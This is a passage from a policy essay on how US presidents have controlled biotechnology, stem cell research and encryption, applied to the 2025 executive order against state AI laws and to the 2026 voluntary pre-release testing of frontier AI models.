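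The Agriculture Department's rules on engineered plants covered fewer of them once developers could work without plant-pest material. In September 2010 Scotts asked whether the rules applied to a lawn grass it had engineered to survive weedkiller. The department replied in July 2011 that they did not, because Scotts had used no plant-pest material. The grass may have posed much the same risks as one made with a plant-pest bacterium, but Scotts needed no permit under those rules.

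### The 2024 ruling against the Agriculture Department

APHIS, the department's plant and animal health agency, spent 16 years trying to update the rules. In 2000 Congress broadened the agency's power over "noxious weeds", which include plants that damage crops, public health or the environment. APHIS proposed in 2008 to apply that power to engineered plants, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It published another version in January 2017, on Barack Obama's last full day in office, and withdrew it that November, under Donald Trump.

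The final rule of May 2020 did not use the weed power, and it exempted engineered plants that breeders could have produced by conventional methods. Reviews under the new process averaged about 41 days, according to department figures in the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). A consumer group complained that most engineered plants would now receive no oversight.

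Farming and environmental groups sued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024), Judge James Donato struck down the rule on December 2, 2024. He agreed with APHIS about its statute. Congress had written that the agriculture secretary "may" restrict weeds, so APHIS could decline to use the power. But it had failed to explain itself, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires, in two ways:

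- **Weeds.** In 2017 APHIS had written that looking only at pest risk was "not sufficient" to identify all the risks of engineered plants. In 2020 it kept that approach without answering its own criticism.
- **Conventional breeding.** APHIS had treated the risks of conventionally bred plants as an acceptable baseline. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its files called that assumption "not scientifically justified", and the rule ignored this conclusion.

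Donato allowed APHIS to disagree with the scientists if it explained why. He ruled for APHIS on another exemption, for certain combinations of plant and trait, because the agency had acknowledged contrary evidence from the same study and answered it by drawing on 30 years of experience with risk assessments.

By then APHIS had exempted at least 99 new plants. Donato thought undoing those exemptions would be chaotic, so he cancelled the rule only from that day on. APHIS (2024) told developers that their existing permits remained valid. The pre-2020 regulations came back into force, and APHIS (2025) amended the published text to match.

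The department has since been looking for a replacement. The USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked whether the department should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms at all. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office received an interim rule from APHIS on June 8, 2026. The department's description of the rule included exemptions for plants the EPA already regulates. An interim rule usually takes effect before the public can comment on it, which would give opponents another argument in court.

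APHIS was still using the older process in November 2026, when it invited comments on Pioneer's petition to free its corn from the genetic engineering rules. A draft assessment found the corn unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified variety, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

Trump in 2019 and Joe Biden in 2022 signed executive orders telling agencies to modernize biotechnology regulation, but neither order relieved APHIS of its duty to give reasons for its decisions.

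### Stem cells: presidents changed the policy and Congress kept its limit

Embryonic stem cells can develop into nearly 200 types of human cell, which makes them valuable for medical research. Isolating them destroys a human embryo, but the resulting line of cells can supply researchers for years. Since 1996 Congress has regularly attached a condition, or rider, called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the spending law that funds NIH. The rider bars federal money for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed".

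Congress wrote the rider before anyone had isolated the cells, so it did not specify whether NIH could fund work on a line that somebody else had created. In January 1999 the health department's top lawyer concluded that it could, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. Bill Clinton's administration adopted that view, but George W. Bush accepted it only in part. In a televised address on August 9, 2001, he announced that the government would fund research only on the 60 or so lines that already existed, so that taxpayers would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. Only about 21 of those lines became available to researchers.

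Bush needed no new law for this because Congress had given NIH money for medical research in general and left it to choose the projects, so a president could narrow the choice. In 2006 majorities in both chambers passed a bill to fund research on newer stem cell lines, made from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Bush vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency. The House voted 235 to 193 to override him, 51 votes short of the required two-thirds. He vetoed a similar bill on June 20, 2007, and on the same day put his policy into writing in Executive Order 13435.

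Obama reversed the policy with Executive Order 13505 in March 2009. NIH then issued guidelines that allowed funding for research on lines regardless of when they were created, if the embryo came from fertility treatment, was no longer needed and had been donated voluntarily. The rider stayed in place, so NIH still could not pay anyone to create a new line.

Neither president's policy applied to researchers who used no federal money. California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research in 2004, while Bush's limit was in force, and privately funded laboratories could go on creating new cell lines. Bush's opponents could therefore work around his limit, which they could not have done with a criminal statute.

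Two researchers who used adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued over Obama's policy because they competed for the same grants. According to Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet?* (2012), they argued that the rider bars any federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. In August 2010 a district judge agreed and stopped the funding, but within weeks an appeals court let the funding resume while the court considered the case.

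The appeals court finally ruled for the government on August 24, 2012, in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (Sentelle, Henderson and Brown, 2012). It had to decide whether "research" in the rider meant the whole process, starting with the destruction of the embryo, or only the project that NIH was paying for. An earlier panel had found the word ambiguous and deferred to NIH's narrower reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, and the court followed that ruling.

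NIH had also refused to answer thousands of comments that opposed all funding of this research. The court excused this, reasoning that an agency "may not simply disregard an Executive Order" and must carry out the president's policy as far as the law permits. Because Obama had ordered more funding, the court considered comments asking for none irrelevant. This is one of the most useful precedents for presidential control because it lets a president's order limit what an agency has to consider. Judge Janice Rogers Brown accepted the result but feared that without clear boundaries it would reduce court review to "rubberstamping preordained results". In their petition to the Supreme Court, published by Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group on their side, the challengers objected to the weight given to the order. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

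The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, so a judge would now have to interpret the rider without deferring to NIH. The separate opinions suggest two ways a judge might read it. Judge Karen Henderson thought the rider plainly forbade the funding. Brown agreed with her that *Chevron* should not apply, but thought Congress had accepted the funding by renewing the rider unchanged while presidents of both parties interpreted it narrowly. The Department of Justice (2012) had made a similar argument. Brown's view seems stronger, since a House committee wrote in a 2001 report that the rider should not block research under Bush's policy. If she is right, the policy's legality depended on years of consent from Congress as well as on the president's order.

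### Encryption: control at the border

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had long treated it as a military technology, but by the early 1990s American companies wanted to build it into ordinary software and telephones. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared they would no longer be able to read the messages they intercepted. No federal law stopped Americans from using strong encryption in the United States.

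The Clinton administration first tried to influence the encryption market through its own purchases. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. The administration made the design a voluntary federal standard in 1994 and bought several thousand telephones that used it, hoping private buyers would follow.

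Few customers bought the Clipper chip. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys the US government kept, and Americans could choose other products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the feature that let investigators find the key. The administration had no power to make anyone buy the chip, and the project faded within a few years.

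Export licensing had more effect. The government classified encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2^56 ≈ 72,000 trillion keys, or 65,536 times as many

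In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption on a message from Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers to try keys. Some companies sold the weak export version everywhere because they did not want to maintain two products. Export controls therefore weakened security inside the United States, although Congress had never decided that they should.

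In November 1996, Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13026. The general export statute had expired, so the controls rested on a declared emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. The administration used its power over exports to get companies to design products in a way it could not order directly.

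In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, went further and urged Congress to consider requiring such access in products sold at home. One House committee approved a bill with that kind of requirement, and a rival bill to relax export controls had more than 250 House sponsors by 1999, but neither became law. A National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, had already concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the country could debate encryption policy without classified information. This weakened the argument that only the executive knew enough to decide.

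Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed a license to publish it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other. It also found that the licensing rules set no clear standards or firm deadlines for officials and did not provide for adequate review by a judge. The government had argued that it was controlling the code's function rather than the ideas it expressed, and the dissenting judge agreed.

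The ruling never became a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the Commerce Department changed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 companies could export encryption of almost any strength to most customers after one technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case helped bring about the change, but sales lost to foreign competitors and the popular bill in Congress probably mattered at least as much. In 1998 activists also built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days, so the government's preferred limit no longer offered much security.

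### What each lever could do for AI

| Policy | Lever | Persons bound | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines (1976) | Funding | Federally supported researchers and, from 1978, their institutions | Long-lived and flexible; NIH was still revising them in 2024 |
| Coordinated Framework (1986) | Existing statutes | Developers whose products those statutes cover | The framework has lasted four decades; APHIS's revised rule lasted about four and a half years |
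| Stem cell policy (2001 and 2009) | Funding | Researchers using federal grants | Two reversals in eight years; Congress's rider stayed |
| Clipper chip (1993) | Purchasing and a voluntary standard | Nobody outside the government | Faded within a few years |
| Encryption licensing (1990s) | Export control | Exporters, including people who posted code online | Partly relaxed in 1996 and largely in 2000 |

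The funding cases suggest that a president can require safety tests for federally funded AI research, or stop paying for some kinds of it. Congress can set limits with a rider, and a court will probably let the president choose within them. The analogy fails for frontier models because private companies pay for them, whereas federal grants paid for much of the research that worried people in 1976. A company could turn down a federal grant and carry on, much as California paid for stem cell research that Bush would not fund.

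The Coordinated Framework is a good precedent for leaving AI in medicine, banking or aviation to the agencies that already regulate those fields. These agencies have the expertise, and their statutes already bind private companies. But an engineered crop has a fairly definite use, while a general-purpose model can have thousands, and its developer may not know which ones customers will choose. Such a model could also escape regulation, as the Scotts grass did, because of how a statute defines what it covers.

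The precedent of encryption controls supports requiring a license to send a model's weights abroad, and current export law already gives the president good authority to require one. Model weights differ from encryption in two ways that strengthen the government's case. Foreign companies could easily replace American encryption products, because a skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Training a frontier model takes far more money and equipment, so an export control might stay effective longer. The free speech objection is also weaker, because people read source code to understand an idea but can't learn much by reading billions of weights.

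A developer could avoid all three levers by taking no federal grants, selling a general-purpose model only to Americans and marketing it for no regulated purpose. The developer in the licensing example fits this description. In 1997 the FBI had a similar problem with encryption sold within the United States, and asked Congress to address it.

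## The 2025 order against state AI laws

Grants, old statutes and export licenses gave presidents some control over researchers and companies. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump tried to gain similar control over state legislatures. He wanted them to stop passing AI laws he considered burdensome. No federal statute prohibited such laws, because Congress had declined twice that year to pass one.

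### Two refusals in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senate rules for such bills exclude provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. In the last drafts, the condition applied only to states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the think tank Institute for Law & AI.

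On July 1, after a compromise on a five-year pause collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a bill that became law three days later. The margin probably overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and senators who would have accepted a pause had little reason to vote for one that was about to lose.

Supporters of a federal measure to block state AI laws tried again in the fall, this time through the annual defense bill, and Trump backed them. In early December Republican leaders conceded that the bill would not include the measure. Trump signed the order the following week.

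### The case for acting without Congress

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, objects to state laws on three grounds: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Trump presented the order as a way to restrain the most onerous laws until Congress sets a national standard. Several House members supported him in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. They argued that a patchwork of state rules could cause the country to lose its lead over China, and that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks.

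The argument about a national market is a good one. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a large, strict state such as California can set terms for people in other states, who have no vote in its legislature. But this is an argument for a federal law, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. The order's stopgap also has no end date. It would last until Congress passes a law that the president is willing to sign, which may never happen.

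The order had critics in both parties. Civil liberties and consumer groups feared it would favor AI companies that already faced little oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order can't preempt a state legislature's actions.

Some conservatives had a more practical complaint about the use of broadband money. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out during the fight over the moratorium that small rural states need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. The threat would therefore work best on states that Trump's own party governs.

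### What the order told agencies to do

The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". A president's policy is not on that list, so a state law that conflicts only with the policy remains in force. The Supreme Court did let an executive order override state libel law in 1974, but that order governed labor relations in the federal workforce and had statutes behind it. Trump's order had no comparable support for overriding state AI laws, and it didn't claim to override any. It gave federal officials tasks that might weaken those laws in other ways:

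| Task | Responsible official | Deadline | Possible effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | A court strikes the law down |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | None directly; the list selects targets for lawsuits and funding cuts |
| Set conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | The state loses money for keeping the law |
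| Review other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | The same, for other programs |
| Explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws | FTC chairman | March 11, 2026 | Companies get an argument to use in court |
| Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | FCC chairman | 90 days after the Commerce list | Preemption, if the FCC has the power |

Trump also asked two advisers to draft legislation, which was not to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or the states' own use of AI. Bullock notes that these exceptions apply only to the draft. Under the order, the task force can still challenge a child safety law, and agencies can still withhold grants because of one.

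### Lawsuits and the interstate commerce argument

To get a court to strike down a state law, the task force must show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. The order suggested looking for conflicts with existing federal regulations, but few of those cover AI. It also suggested arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce.

Courts have long read the commerce clause to limit states even where Congress has passed no law, a principle called the dormant commerce clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. That case concerned Arizona's requirement that companies pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September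 2025 that some state AI laws fail the same test because they impose high costs and are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

The Supreme Court made that argument difficult in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that voters and their representatives should usually weigh such costs and benefits. Bullock concludes that the best-known state AI laws would probably survive. He seems right, but challengers can still make the argument, because six justices in *Ross* kept some version of the *Pike* test.

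Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) notes that a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult material in 1997 because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York, so the law in effect applied everywhere. Companies can now locate their users and adjust a service state by state. In 2025 the Supreme Court took account of such changes when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, though that was a free speech case.

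The point about technology is convincing for a law on how a chatbot talks to children, because a company can change the chatbot's behavior in one state, but it is less convincing for rules about the model itself. If California adopted the licensing example as state law, a developer that runs its model on its own servers could block Californians until it had a license. A developer that publishes the weights could not, because anyone can copy them and send them to California. If the state penalized that developer anyway, California's licensing rule would in practice control release nationwide, and the developer would have a credible claim under *Pike*.

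### The Colorado case

The Justice Department used neither of the order's suggestions in its first big case. A Colorado law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide matters such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and to keep extensive records. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law was due to take effect on June 30.

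On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

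The department's objection to the exemption looks stronger than its objection to the rest of the law. The Supreme Court has recently been hostile to racial preferences, even well-meant ones, and a court could strike down the exemption and leave the other provisions in place. A ruling that governments may not make companies avoid unintended disparities would go much further. Federal employment law has long held employers liable for some practices that disadvantage one group without good reason, so the department's argument would also threaten a statute that Congress passed.

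The department did not need Trump's order to make this case. Its claim came from the Constitution, and a 1964 civil rights statute already lets the attorney general join some equal protection suits. But xAI cited the order in its complaint, according to Ko and Stroud (2026) in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, using a presidential policy statement to support a private lawsuit.

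Colorado changed its law before the courts resolved the dispute. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that SB 26-189 dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, and that a federal court paused enforcement. The administration can fairly count this as a success, but the law already faced opposition within Colorado. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed the original law but later criticized it and supported federal preemption to get rid of it. The legislature had also postponed the law in 2025, months before Trump signed the order. The lawsuit and the approaching deadline probably hurried a change that many in Colorado already wanted.

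In August 2026 the Justice Department again sided with xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view. The filing appears to conflict with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

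The department formed another AI group in November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. By contrast, the Litigation Task Force's only job under the order is to challenge state laws.

### Conditions on broadband money

The largest sum at stake comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025 the Commerce Department cut the program's costs by changing its rules. This left about $21 billion in what the government calls non-deployment funds, meaning money for purposes other than the planned construction. The order makes states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

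Courts let Congress attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, they relate to the program's purpose, and the threatened loss isn't so large that states have no real choice. The Supreme Court applied the last limit in 2012, when it barred the federal government from withdrawing existing Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the program. An agency also needs a statute that lets it impose the condition, and the BEAD statute doesn't mention AI. To connect the two, the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI services that need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how requiring AI companies to publish safety plans would stop broadband construction.

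States won a similar case in November 2025. The Transportation Department had required states to help with immigration enforcement as a condition of its grants. A federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

A suit over BEAD would be harder for the states to win. Congress exempted decisions under the program from the Administrative Procedure Act. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, courts must uphold those decisions unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that a condition on AI laws falls outside the statute altogether, an argument courts accept only in narrow circumstances.

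The administration has so far delayed the BEAD money but has not openly refused it to anyone over AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, missed the March deadline for setting conditions on the money. Its head, Arielle Roth, then told a House subcommittee to expect guidance on about $20 billion "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

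A notice came out on September 3, but it only directed some of the money to homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that guidance on other uses must wait until the agency knows what this round will cost. Its steps could take:

- 97 days to settle the list of locations + 90 for bidding + 90 for federal review = 277 days, or until early June 2027.

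At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators pressed the Commerce Department for the missing guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay itself puts pressure on states, because a state that wants the money and is considering an AI bill doesn't know whether the bill would cost it any funding, and it has no decision to challenge in court.

A dispute over telecommunications conditions, rather than AI ones, suggests that states will accept terms they object to in order to get broadband money. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion for construction, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse the money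 because they feared the conditions would effectively nullify that law.

Trump also told agencies to look for other grants they could condition in the same way. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it through discretionary grants. Some of the statutes that authorize these grants may give an agency enough freedom to consider a state's AI laws, but most probably don't.

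### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump wanted the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The agency released a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. In the announcement, the FTC (2026) suggested that Colorado's law, which the state had already changed by then, appears to coerce companies into altering what their models produce. It also suggested that federal law implicitly overrides such laws wherever the two conflict.

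The underlying legal rule is sound. When nobody can obey both a state law and a federal law, the federal law overrides the state law. If a state ordered lenders to show customers false credit scores and present them as accurate, a lender that complied would be deceiving its customers, so federal law would free it from the state's order.

Colorado's original law covered only differences in treatment or outcome that were already "unlawful", and it never required a false output. Bullock adds that even an inaccurate output need not deceive anyone if the company explains it properly. He also found no earlier case of the FTC using its power over deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

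Two civil liberties groups filed comments against the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), rejected the suggestion that a company could break federal law by obeying a state's AI law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place.

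Like other agency guidance, the final statement would not be legally binding, and judges wouldn't have to accept the FTC's view of preemption. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's announcement that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. But companies could cite the FTC's statement when they resist a state law or lobby for a weaker one.

### The FCC's missing authority

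The FCC's task could in theory have the most effect, because a valid federal regulation preempts conflicting state laws. But it is hard to find a statute that lets the FCC regulate AI models. The Communications Act covers telecommunications services, and a language model isn't one. A federal appeals court also held in 2019 that the FCC cannot preempt state rules in an area it has no power to regulate. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, studied the precedents and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as Bullock reports.

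The order also required the FCC to wait for the Commerce Department's list of state laws. That list was due on March 11, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the department had not published it. The delay held up the broadband conditions too, because they were to apply to states on the list.

### Which Youngstown category fits

The order is hard to place in one Youngstown category because its parts draw on different powers. The part about challenging state laws in court has Congress's authorization, or at worst falls in the category where Congress has been silent. Congress has put the Justice Department in charge of the government's lawsuits, and a president may tell the department which kinds of case to look for. A judge still decides whether the state law is valid.

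Withholding broadband money is more doubtful, because the power to spend belongs to Congress. Opponents would put it in the category of actions against Congress's will, citing the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove a provision that used the same program to put pressure on the same kind of state law. In a useful precedent from 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's first-term order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court noted that Congress had considered and rejected similar measures.

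The administration can reasonably reply that the Senate rejected a ten-year pause on most state AI laws but never voted on a narrower condition aimed at a few of them. Rejecting a provision also does not create a law. In the steel case, Congress had turned down seizures while writing a law that gave the president another way to handle strikes, but the 2025 budget act contains no other procedure for dealing with state AI laws. In the order, Trump told officials to stay within federal law, so on paper he asked for nothing that Congress had forbidden.

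This reply is a stronger defense of the order than of an actual cutoff of funds. If the Commerce Department denied a state its share because of an AI law, a court would have to decide whether anything in the BEAD statute allowed that, and the Senate's vote would make it harder to argue that Congress had implicitly agreed. Until the department denies a state funds on that basis, states have little to sue over.

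### How states responded

State legislatures kept passing AI laws. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted at least one that year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), and legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring developers of large models to plan against catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check that they follow their plans. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent".

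These totals may not reflect bills that legislators weakened or never introduced. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed safety and transparency duties for AI developers. A committee approved the bill unanimously, but it failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. Ko and Stroud also describe an Arizona proposal to label misleading AI-generated media. They had helped develop it, and it stalled after Trump signed the order. They call the result "managed federalism", in which states keep their legal powers but hesitate to use them.

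The Utah case is good evidence of deterrence because federal officials intervened directly. The Arizona case is weaker evidence because most early proposals fail anyway, and Ko and Stroud attribute the halt only partly to the order. Tech Policy Press suggests, based on the totals, that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws.

State attorneys general have used laws that the order doesn't target. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They relied on general bans on unfair and deceptive trade practices, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Those bans apply to every business, so a state that repealed all its AI statutes to satisfy the federal government could still bring the same case.

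## Voluntary agreements and government purchasing in place of law

A president can ask AI companies for voluntary commitments, or tell agencies to buy only from companies that accept his terms. Neither method requires a new statute, and companies rarely sue over terms they have agreed to, so both appeal to a White House that doesn't want to wait for Congress. Outsiders also find both hard to challenge.

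### The 2023 commitments

Joe Biden's administration began with voluntary promises from AI companies. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined later. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but Congress never passed a law to put such regulations in place.

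*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't want to describe to potential thieves, but the public couldn't tell which of them had kept this promise.

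### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump came into office opposed to most AI regulation, but models that could break into computer systems changed his administration's approach. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

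The White House planned to sign a broader order the same month, then called off the signing. Under a draft, the government would have asked for up to 90 days of access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that industry complained of overregulation and Trump worried about losing the American lead over China. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, cut the period to 30 days.

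Under section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, the process works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
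4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Some news reports, including NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, describe it as the 30 days before public release. Developers still decide when to release a model, and the government has no veto, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

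The order's licensing clause only prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authorization for a mandatory license. Defense One overstates the clause by describing it as forbidding agencies to require licenses. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by statute, including export licensing.

The government used that authority the same month. It put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively removed them from the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available. Export law does not restrict domestic sales, but an online service has users in many countries, and a developer that cannot quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones may have to stop serving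 everyone.

OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Both companies may have cooperated willingly, since tests by government experts are useful to them, but they had also just seen what could happen to a competitor's product.

### What agencies had built by late 2026

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The tests and thresholds are classified. Officials decided to show the framework itself, which is unclassified, only to participating companies, and it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

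People who attended briefings told Axios some of what it contains. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

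The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap, because nobody can recall the copies. The administration could answer that it makes sense to start with closed models because the most capable American models are closed. That argument is reasonable only until an open model crosses the classified threshold.

Much of the government's testing experience is in a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose position has weakened. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and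 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

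Moving testers to the White House barely changes who commands them, since Commerce staff already answer to the president through the secretary. The loss of published research matters more, because Congress and outside scientists could have used that research to check the government's judgments. A related problem, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but the centers already have secure facilities and government contracts.

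### The September accord

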